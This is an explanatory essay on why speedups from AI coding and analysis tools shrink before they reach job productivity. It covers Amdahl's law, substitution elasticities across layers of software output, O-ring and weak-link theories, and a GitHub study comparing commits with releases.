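# Why task speedups from AI coding and analysis tools shrink before they reach overall job productivity

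## Tasks, jobs and finished output

AI coding and analysis tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and edit code, query databases and run analyses. Much of the evidence on how these tools affect output comes from software developers, who adopted them early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant website for storing code and working on it together. They estimate that developers who adopt every generation of AI tool make about 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but only about 30% more releases (versions that reach users).

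Those two figures do not cover quite the same tools, because autonomous agents, the newest kind, can add commits but cannot issue releases. Without autonomous agents, commits rose about 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases but is still far larger.

A **task** is a unit of work with its own start and end, such as writing one function or one database query. A **job** is everything a worker does to deliver finished output, including meetings, checking and waiting on others. **Task speedup** is the time a task takes without the tool divided by the time it takes with the tool. **Job productivity** is the value of finished output per hour, counting all hours worked in the job. A developer can have a task speedup of 5 on one task while their job productivity for the month hardly changes.

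METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that economics has no standard way to divide work into tasks. Fixing a bug might count as one task, or it might be split into reproducing the fault, finding its cause, changing the code and writing a test. Someone who times only the code change will report a different speedup from someone who times the whole fix, even for the same work.

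### Time saved, speed and extra output

A tool that halves the time a task takes makes the worker twice as fast at it, so someone who did only that task would produce 100% more per hour. These three figures describe the same result and are easy to confuse. If the tool saves a share *s* of the time, the task speedup is 1 / (1 − *s*), and the proportional increase in output per hour is the speedup minus 1.

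| Time saved | Task speedup | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 64% | 2.8 | 180% |
| 80% | 5 | 400% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

Percentages of time saved understate differences in speedup near the top of the range. For example, going from 80% to 90% doubles the speedup. The last column is valid only if the worker fills the saved time with more of the same task.

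The 64% row matches the GitHub result for commits. The 30% rise in releases is a factor of 1.3, or about 23% less time per release if developers work the same hours as before. GitHub does not record hours, so nobody can check this assumption from its data.

In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Demirer and colleagues describe this as a 19% fall in productivity, but taking 19% longer is a speedup of 0.84, or about 16% less output per hour.

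A measured speedup also depends on the baseline and on which kind of time is counted. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because the baseline was an older AI, the figure doesn't show how much either model speeds up work compared with using no AI. The pilot measured *hands-on time*, the hours someone actively spends on a piece of work. A tool can cut hands-on time without changing *elapsed time*, the calendar time from start to delivery, and vice versa.

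Researchers who estimate very large task speedups tend to warn against treating them as gains in job productivity. METR (2026) estimated time savings from the records of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used the agent. The researcher behind the analysis believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower and treated the savings factor as a soft upper bound.

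### One software change, from request to release

Suppose a user of a budgeting app asks for a way to export her transactions to a spreadsheet. Someone on the team enters the request as an *issue*, an item in the project's tracker where developers describe and discuss a piece of work and link to the relevant code. The team then settles the *specification*, a description of exactly what to build, including which columns and dates to export and how to handle transactions in foreign currencies. The specification may be two sentences in the issue for a small team, or a signed document at a bank.

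A developer takes the issue and opens a *branch*, a separate line of the project's code where changes do not affect anyone else's work. The developer writes code there and periodically saves it as a commit, which anyone can later reverse. The developer also writes *tests*, short programs that run the new code on known inputs and check the results. For the export feature, a test might feed in three transactions and confirm that the spreadsheet has three rows.

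When the work looks complete, the developer opens a *pull request*, a request to merge the changes into the project. In the *review* that follows, another developer reads the code, asks questions and often requests changes, and this may take several rounds. Once the reviewer approves, someone *merges* the branch into the main branch, the version of the code that the whole team shares. The user still cannot export anything until the *release*, when the team packages the code under a version number, with a list of changes, and issues it. One release usually includes many merged changes, so a finished feature may wait a while before it ships.

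A data science project starts with a question somebody needs answered. The analyst finds the data, gets permission to use it, cleans it, builds an analysis or a statistical model, checks the result and explains it to whoever asked. That person then makes a decision, which is the closest thing the project has to a software release.

### Three generations of coding tools

**Autocomplete** tools suggest code as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first that developers adopted widely. It proposes the next few lines based on the code and comments already on the screen, and the developer accepts or ignores them. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and developers began copying code between a chat window and their editor. Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out of their three generations because people use them on many platforms and for many things besides code.

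**Supervised agents** arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves or rejects the changes, and remains responsible for adding them to the project. Claude Code and the agent modes of Copilot and the code editor Cursor work this way. Economists often call these tools sync agents because the developer and the agent work at the same time.

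**Autonomous agents**, or async agents, do an assigned task alone. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would a colleague, and the agent starts up on a remote machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request. It notifies the developer only when the draft is open. The developer can then ask for revisions or merge the result. OpenAI's Codex works in much the same way. The distinction between supervised and autonomous use has become less clear, though, because Codex and Claude Code can both work either way, depending on how big a task the developer hands over and how closely they watch.

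In the export example, autocomplete helps while the developer writes code. A supervised agent can write both the code and the tests. An autonomous agent can take the issue and return a pull request.

By late 2026, agents can do much more alone than in 2025. METR wrote in the May note cited above that coding agents could complete some software projects that would take a person days to weeks. It based this on tests in which agents reproduce existing software, which is unusually well-specified work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that, as of September, carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

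Performance is uneven, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Agents do best where a program can check the answer. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on such tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

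Estimates of how long a task an agent can handle also differ greatly between benchmarks and workplaces. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which at the 50% level is the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) used the stricter 80% level to compare benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam converted the benchmark-based horizons from scores on a different index, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

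### Units of output

How much more a developer produces with these tools depends on what researchers count. They have no agreed measure of a developer's productivity, so they count what has been recorded.

The export feature can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Without AI, the developer spends ten hours on it and produces 200 lines of code in four commits and one pull request. With an agent, the developer spends five hours and produces 900 lines, because the agent writes more tests and longer comments, in eight commits and two pull requests. Either way, the feature goes out in the monthly release. Depending on what they measured, studies of this work could correctly report a 350% gain in lines of code, a 100% gain in commits or pull requests, a twofold speedup on the task, or no change in releases.

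Each unit misleads in a different way. Nine hundred lines of code may do no more than 200 would have. How often a developer commits is largely habit. A release can contain a corrected typo or a year's work, so the number of releases may stay flat even though each one now contains more. In the GitHub study, the 50% rise in projects means that developers contributed to more distinct repositories (a repository holds one project's code), which is not the same as making 50% more products. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from the MIT Sloan School of Management, lists merging as the fifth of the six stages of development, but the researchers counted repositories at that stage.

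Releases come closest to finished output, since users can only use what has been released. But a count of releases doesn't measure their value or the hours spent on them, and job productivity as defined above requires both.

Even when two studies count the same thing, they can report different gains because they average differently. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3, and another goes from 50 to 55. Their individual gains average 105%, but their combined output rises by only about 14%, from 51 commits to 58. Demirer and colleagues average the individual gains because they want to know how the typical adopter is affected. A company measuring its total output would want the combined figure. The GitHub study found larger percentage gains among less active developers, so the choice of method affects the result.

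Published results on AI coding tools appear to conflict. Field experiments on autocomplete found gains of roughly 26%. For agents, the 2025 trial found a slowdown, other studies found gains of 35–40%, and the GitHub study found that supervised agents alone more than doubled commits. These studies differ in tools, dates and kinds of developer as well as in the unit they measure, so the cleanest evidence that the unit matters comes from studies that measure several outcomes for the same people or firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that coding productivity rose after firms adopted AI assistants and agents, but software output did not rise to match. Similarly, OpenAI says its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expects overall research progress to lag behind both.

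Timing tasks directly, which seems to avoid the trouble with counting, has become harder. METR (2026) reported in February that its newer timing experiment gave an unreliable signal. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed some of the people the tools help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some participants now ran several agents at once, so their hours could not be assigned to a single task.

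## Why a job speeds up less than its fastest task

### Amdahl's law

When a tool speeds up one part of a job, the other parts take as long as before. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Some steps of a program have to run one after another, so extra processors help only with the steps that can run side by side. Engineers later turned his argument into a formula, Amdahl's law, which also applies to a person's work week.

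Suppose a job takes one unit of time without the tool, and a share *p* of that time goes on tasks the tool speeds up. If the task speedup is *s*, those tasks now take *p*/*s*. Everything else still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup of the whole job:

speedup of the job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them coding, so *p* is 0.3. A tool that makes her coding three times faster cuts those 12 hours to 4. The other 28 hours don't change, so the same work now takes 32 hours, a speedup of 40/32 = 1.25. Even if the tool wrote code instantly, the work would still take 28 hours, a speedup of 40/28 ≈ 1.43. A larger speedup would require the tool to shorten some of the other 28 hours too.

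She still works 40 hours, though, so the 1.25 speedup depends on what she does with the eight hours she saves. To finish 25% more, she has to do 25% more of everything, which means five hours of coding with the tool and 35 hours of meetings, design, debugging and other work. If she keeps coding for 12 hours, she produces three times as much code but finishes no more features, assuming each feature still needs as much of the other work as before.

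Once a task is several times faster, more speed adds little to the overall job speedup. Raising her task speedup from 3 to 10 raises the job speedup from 1.25 to 1.37. A threefold speedup on 24 hours of her week instead of 12 would raise it to 1.67. The tool can also add work. If, in the original 12-hour case, she spends four extra hours a week writing instructions and checking results, the week takes 36 hours and the job speedup drops to 1.11.

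Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used similar arithmetic about office work in May 2026. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Amdahl's law limits such a worker's speedup to tenfold. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that the remaining tenth might grow to fill the day, but points out that there might instead be less work and fewer workers. Which of these happens depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which Amdahl's law leaves out.

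### How much of the week goes on coding

Much of the evidence on *p* for developers comes from surveys at Microsoft. For *Today was a Good Day* (2019), Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from developers there about how they had spent their workdays and what made those days good or typical. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a study of an AI coding plugin, cites this research for the conclusion that developers "spend little time on development".

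A newer survey, *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), asked Microsoft developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the last five workdays. Coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than communication and meetings at about 12%. Debugging took about 9%, designing systems about 6% and code review about 5%. The rest went to activities such as security work, customer support tickets and setting up development environments. The developers said they would ideally spend only about 20% of their week coding.

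These figures are rough. Only 484 of the 6,000 people invited completed the survey, all of them worked for one company, and they estimated their own hours. Microsoft was also running a security push at the time, which probably took hours away from coding. Still, other surveys with similarly detailed lists of activities give figures in the same range. *Knowledge Activation* puts those figures at 11–16%, but also cites research in which the share exceeds 60% when "coding" includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

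The choice between a narrow and a broad definition of coding matters more in Amdahl's law than the choice between a good tool and a perfect one:

| Share of the week the tool speeds up | Those tasks 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 16% | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Which row of the table applies depends on the tool. Autocomplete belongs near the top, and agents belong further down because they also debug and draft documentation. As a rough check, the GitHub result implied 23% less time per release if hours were unchanged. A tool that affected only 11% of the week could save at most 11%, even if it made that work instant. So either the tools helped with much more than writing code, or these developers spend more of their time coding than Microsoft's do, or they worked longer hours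 or shipped smaller releases. A larger coding share is plausible because many of them work on open projects with few meetings.

Measuring *p* after people have started using the tool makes the formula underestimate the overall speedup. In the 40-hour example, coding falls from 12 of 40 hours (30%) to 4 of 32 (12.5%). With *p* at 12.5%, the formula predicts that a threefold coding speedup gives an overall speedup of only 1.09, but the actual speedup was 1.25.

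Developers interviewed for Engineering Enablement's *Why aren't AI productivity gains higher?* gave a similar explanation for modest gains. Their most common reason was that coding is a small part of the work. One said AI could take hours or a day off a larger task, but that this did not mean shipping three times as many pull requests: "Just means a 4d task can take 3." That is a speedup of 1.33, and the developer said it doesn't happen every day. The quotations are anonymous and the newsletter's publisher sells tools for measuring developer productivity, so the interviews are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as proof of it.

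Plugin users surveyed in *Knowledge Activation* reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. That is 6.5% of a 40-hour week, or a job speedup of about 1.07. If they spend only 11–16% of the week actively coding, the same saving is roughly 40–60% of their coding time.

### Brooks's argument in 1986

Software engineers had a version of this argument long before language models. In "No Silver Bullet" (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulty of making software into two parts. The essential part is working out what the software must do and how its pieces fit together, then checking that the design is right. The accidental part is expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run on a machine. By "accidental" he meant difficulties that come from how people build software at a given time, rather than from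 the problem itself.

Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would improve productivity tenfold within a decade. He applied the logic of Amdahl's law. Removing all the accidental work makes a job ten times faster only if that work takes up at least nine-tenths of the total, and he didn't believe it did. Earlier advances such as high-level programming languages had already removed a lot of it. He considered the candidates of his day, including artificial intelligence and automatic programming, and expected none of them to achieve a tenfold gain.

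The arithmetic still holds, but agents now do a fair amount of the design and testing that Brooks could treat as work for people. If there is a complete specification or an older program to copy, an agent can do most of what remains, including some of what Brooks counted as essential. Then *p* is close to 1 and his limit hardly applies. But most requests begin with someone who doesn't yet know exactly what they want. A developer quoted by Engineering Enablement said that most of a task is putting a fuzzy problem into clear words. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the same point about computers in general, which invert matrices very quickly but still need people to decide which matrix to invert.

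### When the steps are complements

Applied to a job, Amdahl's law assumes that each feature needs a fixed number of hours of coding and a fixed number of hours of everything else. In practice, people can change that mix a little. When code is quick to write, a team can build two versions of the export screen and try both instead of holding a meeting to choose one. It can also have an agent write far more tests, so that the reviewer doesn't have to read as closely.

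The **elasticity of substitution**, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose code becomes 10% cheaper relative to review. If σ is 1, a firm minimizing its costs will use about 10% more code per hour of review. If σ is 0.25, it will use only about 2.5% more, because extra code does little to replace review. If σ is 0, the proportions never change, as with left and right shoes. Inputs with σ below 1 are called **complements**.

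In their GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a stack of layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each layer a developer combines what comes up from the layer below with some effort of her own, such as checking that a set of commits belongs together. If x is the output from below, e is the effort at this layer, and α sets their relative weights, the layer produces

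y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Now let a tool multiply x by a factor A while e stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives the **pass-through**, the gain that survives to this layer:

gain at the next layer = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The weight of the upstream output, θ (theta), is αx^ρ / (αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ). If upstream output rises by 1%, this layer's output rises by about θ%.

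When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. Even with unlimited upstream output, the gain at the next layer cannot exceed

ceiling = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Take θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the latter being the value Demirer and colleagues estimate for GitHub developers. Then ρ is −3. If upstream output doubles, A^ρ is 1/8, the bracket is 0.75 × 1/8 + 0.25 = 0.344, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.43. The ceiling is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. To go up another layer, put the result back into the formula as the new A:

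| Layers above the gain | Upstream output doubles | Upstream output is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

More than half of the extra output disappears at the first layer, and each later layer removes less. Five layers up, unlimited code raises output barely more than doubling the code does. A tool's effect on releases therefore depends heavily on its position in the stack. With these values, a tool that raises output by 11% one layer below the release increases releases as much as one that doubles output five layers below.

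Gains also shrink quickly within a single layer. The first doubling of upstream output adds 43%, the second adds about 10%, and all further doublings together add less than 2%. The gains shrink because θ falls from 0.75 to about 0.27 after the first doubling. It falls because code is now plentiful and the developer's own effort is scarce.

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's law with θ in place of *p* and A in place of *s*. The overall gain is smaller than Amdahl's law gives when σ is below 0.5 and larger when σ is above 0.5.

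An error in σ makes little difference to a forecast of what a twofold upstream gain will do, but it can make a forecast of full automation badly wrong. With θ at 0.75, a doubling upstream gives an overall gain of 1.43 if σ is 0.25, 1.60 if it is 0.5 and 1.68 if it is 1. The ceilings on the overall gain are much further apart: 1.59 if σ is 0.25, 4 if it is 0.5 and no ceiling if it is 1.

Other estimates of σ come from much larger units than a software team. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for tasks across the US economy. It bases this on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour, including a literature review that finds a mean of 0.3, while recent individual estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms replace labour with machinery partly by automating new tasks, which makes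 labour and machinery look easier to exchange than the tasks themselves are. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since the 1990s, yet the share of income that businesses pay for computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of that decade to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen. This evidence makes a value below 1 plausible for code and human effort too, though it doesn't settle whether the right number for a particular team is 0.25 or 0.5.

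### O-rings and weak links

In 1993 Michael Kremer published a theory of production in which a product needs many steps and its quality is the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, so one poor step can spoil the whole product. He named the theory after O-rings, the rubber seals that became brittle and leaked when the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in record cold in 1986, causing it to break apart. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's point that failure at any one step makes the entire process fail.

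Suppose an analysis has five steps and each has a 90% chance of being right. All five are right 59% of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to 66%. If the other four steps had already been perfect, the same improvement would have raised it from 90% to 100%. Improving a step is worth more when the other steps are more reliable, so, as Autor adds, automating some steps raises the value of the human steps that remain. *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015) applied the theory to software delivery, where an update also has to get through every step before it reaches a user.

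Jones uses the term "weak links" for scarce steps that hold back total output. He notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. In Jones and Tonetti's formal version, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1 and output is unlimited at every task but one, total output equals the output of that one task.

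The O-ring theory and weak links limit speedups in different ways, though Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, treats them as the same theory. In Kremer's O-ring theory, a 10% improvement in the quality of one step improves the product by 10%, and the gain is limited because no step can be better than perfect. With weak links, the same 10% improvement adds less to output as the step becomes plentiful, so the gain is limited even if the step could improve forever. Kremer's theory therefore suits errors, and weak links suit quantities such as lines of code.

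Jones's illustrations for the whole economy show how low the weak-link ceiling can be. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with θ = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling formula implies that free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. In another of his calculations, which the blog post describes as purely illustrative, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of all inputs to the economy, and total output rises by 19%. The ceiling formula gives the same result with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2.

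Jones and Tonetti offer a historical parallel to the finding that *p* matters more than *s*. They estimate that if American firms had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, while the machines improved at their actual pace, 87% of the growth in productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. Most of the growth depended on using machines for more tasks. The estimate is preliminary and relies partly on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step the two economists call heroic.

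### Models of linked tasks

Three recent theories cover the links between tasks in more detail, and they differ on how much of a speedup in one task reaches the whole job.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, combine Kremer's rule that task qualities multiply with a worker who has a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time doing the remaining tasks better. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who puts more care into strategy once document review is automated. Suppose a job has four equal tasks and a machine takes over one without changing its quality. The other three each get a third more time. If their quality rose in proportion to time, the whole job would be (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37 times as good, whereas Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.33. Proportional improvement is a generous assumption, since a second careful reading of a contract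 usually finds less than the first. Still, the example shows how a job can gain more than Amdahl's law allows if the worker uses the freed time to do better work rather than more work.

The model also implies that firms may adopt several tools at once, or none. Automating one task changes the return on automating the next, so a tool that isn't worth buying alone may be worth buying with another. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks are complements, indices that add up the share of tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers it displaces. Jones gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them because computers would read the scans, but there are more radiologists now and they earn more. Their work other than reading scans became the scarce part of the job.

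The order of the work doesn't matter in that model, but it is central to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a data scientist with five steps: define the business question, find the data, build the analysis, draft the report and present the findings. AI can do the middle three as one chain, and the data scientist checks only the report, not the data or the analysis separately. Checking therefore takes roughly the same effort for a long chain as for a short one, but a longer chain is more likely to go wrong somewhere.

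Suppose each check takes an hour, the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and failed work has to be redone. Checking each of the three steps takes 3.3 hours on average. Checking only the final result takes about 1.4 hours, even though all three steps are right only 73% of the time. At 50% reliability, checking only the final result is slower, taking eight hours instead of six. The two methods take equally long at about 58% reliability. Until the AI reaches that point, small improvements don't change how the data scientist works, but once it does, the data scientist drops two of the three checks at once. This is why the model predicts that improvements in AI can show up in productivity in jumps.

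The usual advice to give each step to whoever does it best can also slow a job down if it breaks up a chain of AI steps. Suppose the data scientist could build the analysis by hand in 0.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours to run and check it with AI. Doing it by hand would break the chain in two and add a check on the data, so the whole job would take about 3.1 hours, compared with 1.4 if AI did all three steps. Two jobs with the same *p* can therefore gain different amounts, because one check can cover adjacent AI steps, while AI steps separated by human work each need their own.

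Demirer, Horton and colleagues find some support for this in data on American occupations and business processes. AI does neighbouring steps much more often than expected by chance. It is also more likely to do a given step in workflows where it does the surrounding steps, and it does fewer of the steps suited to it when they are scattered through a workflow. A language model worked out the order of tasks in the occupational data, but the pattern also appears in processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. This evidence covers which steps AI does, not how much faster the work goes. The model also depends on a report being as easy to check when AI chose the data as when a person did. A well-written report can hide that the AI used the wrong table, and skipping the checks then leads to rework later.

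*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how hard it is to separate one task from the rest. In a weak bundle, separation is easy, so AI takes over the task and the person's job narrows. In a strong bundle, separation is hard, so AI helps with part of the work and the person still delivers the whole service. Garicano's essay *The task is not the job* lists three things that make a bundle strong. Demand may be unpredictable, so nobody knows in advance whether a customer's question is routine. Doing one task may make someone better at another. When several people or tools produce something together, it may be hard to tell whose mistake caused a failure.

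His example of a weak bundle is travel agents, who lost bookings to websites. Their employment in the United States is more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Those who remain took on more complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. His example of a strong bundle is a Chinese customer service company that has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents. A senior manager there said that handing conversations back and forth between AI and people would require too much coordination.

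Amdahl's law assumes that the other 28 hours of the week stay the same, but they may not if doing one task makes someone better at another. A developer who wrote the code herself knows it well, which helps her debug it or explain it to a reviewer. If an agent writes it, the coding hours fall but some of the other hours may rise. Garicano and colleagues focus mainly on pay and employment and don't estimate this effect. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July, reports that he expects productivity to rise where AI automates or assists, but expects work that rests on authority and relationships to cap the overall gains.

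### If people can move their time

Amdahl's law assumes that a job combines its tasks in fixed proportions, but it lets the developer move the hours she saves to wherever she needs them. The pass-through formula lets the proportions change but keeps the hours on each task fixed. When upstream output doubles, the developer puts the same effort into the next layer as before, and the time she saved on writing code goes unused. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification. Developers would adjust, but the model with full adjustment has no solution that can be written as a simple formula.

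The formula therefore understates the gain for someone who does both steps herself. She can spend the hours she saves on coding on assembling and checking the code, where an extra hour adds the most because the two steps are complements. Jones and Tonetti find the same effect in whole economies, where output rises when machines take over some tasks and the same number of workers concentrate on the rest. With θ and σ as above, moving her time freely would raise the 1.43 to about 1.6 and the ceiling to well above 1.59.

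Assuming that people don't move freed time to later steps is less pessimistic when someone else does the next step. A developer with a free afternoon can't give the person who approves releases more hours, and may lack the knowledge or permission to do that person's work. The GitHub developers were free to rearrange their weeks, and their releases still rose far less than their commits did. If they did move time to later steps, code and human effort must be even harder to substitute for each other than a σ of 0.25 suggests, because the extra effort should have helped more of the gain in commits reach releases. The estimate of 0.25 therefore already reflects any adjustments developers made between 2022 and 2026. It should describe gains of the size they experienced reasonably well, but the ceiling for unlimited code lies far outside that range and is much less certain.

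## From lines of code to released software

The elasticity of 0.25 comes from records of developers' GitHub activity between 2022 and early 2026. Commits, pull requests and releases in public projects are visible to anyone, but they often don't show which AI tools a developer used. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave Demirer and colleagues confidential data on when people subscribed to Copilot and how often they used each feature from April to December 2025. For other companies' tools, the researchers looked for traces in public code. Claude Code reads a configuration file called CLAUDE.md, so they used the date of a developer's first commit to such a file as the adoption date. OpenAI's Codex puts its work on branches whose names begin with "codex/". Copilot's autonomous agent also leaves a trace, because it opens pull requests from its own account.

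They also estimated what each adopter would have done without the tool by matching adopters to similar developers from a year earlier. Each match had opened a pull request on the same calendar date one year before and had never adopted any of the tools in the study. Among the developers who met these conditions, they chose the one whose number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. For tools whose adoption dates came from Copilot records, they matched by week instead and required a commit as well as a pull request. A comparison group from the same year would have been riskier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately, and the rest were probably less active to begin with.

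The researchers divided each person's weekly output by their average over the eleven weeks before adoption, then compared the change for adopters with that for their matches. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people experiment heavily at first. Commits by users of supervised agents were 259% higher in the first week but settled at 109% higher.

Most people who adopt an autonomous agent also use supervised ones. For these developers, Demirer and colleagues credited commits in the autonomous agent's pull requests to that agent, and any change in the developers' other commits to supervised agents.

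### Two tools without AI

People often try a new tool when they start a new project, so their output might have risen anyway. To see how large this effect could be, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two non-AI products, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, so it behaves the same on any machine. Docker is a close parallel to Claude Code because the researchers detected the use of both from a file that a developer adds to a project.

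Commits jumped after people adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, but most of the jump disappeared within about five weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 23% higher for Docker. Docker probably makes some developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% increase for supervised agents still leaves 86%.

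Adopters of Docker, the placebo, had larger gains than autocomplete adopters in files changed (68% against 51%), pull requests (22% against 11%) and releases (12% against 10%). The paper describes the placebo effects as much smaller than those of AI tools at every layer, but only supervised agents had larger effects than Docker at every layer, and for releases the difference is modest (20% against 12%). Autonomous agents had a smaller effect than Docker on files changed (52% against 68%). Some of Docker's apparent effect may come from AI, since developers who first used Docker in 2025 had better AI tools available than their matches from 2024. Even so, the 10% rise in releases after autocomplete is too small to distinguish from what adopters of an ordinary tool might show.

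### Gains at each layer

The table gives the estimated change in each kind of output in weeks 21 to 30. "Projects" again counts the repositories a developer contributed to.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
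| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none given | +12% |

The headline figures of 180% for commits and 30% for releases are sums across the AI columns. Adding the columns assumes that each generation of tools adds to the gains from the previous one, but the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents raise pull requests by more than commits because they open pull requests themselves.

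The paper gives two reasons for not reporting a release figure for autonomous agents. The main text says that these agents cannot issue a release, so their effect is zero by construction. A note to the results says instead that nobody can separate the agent's contribution to a release from the developer's. The second reason is more convincing, because a person can release code that an agent wrote. Nearly three-quarters of the adoptions behind the 20% figure for supervised agents were by people who also used autonomous ones. The 20% therefore probably already includes whatever autonomous agents added to releases, and the full 180% for commits may be the right figure to compare with the 30% for releases after all.

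The 20% average also combines very different results. Releases rose 29% for Claude Code users, but only about 1% for users of Copilot's supervised agent and not at all for Codex users. The paper does not establish whether Claude Code users saw a larger increase because it is a better tool or because it attracts more skilled developers.

For each week, the researchers counted how many of the projects a developer had committed to in the last twelve weeks issued at least one release. A colleague's release counts, and two releases of one project in the same week count once. Someone who contributes to more projects will therefore tend to score higher even if none of those projects ships more often. Since users of supervised agents contributed to 26% more projects, the 20% rise may include little or no increase in how often each project ships. On the other hand, the measure cannot show any gain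 for a project that already had a release every week.

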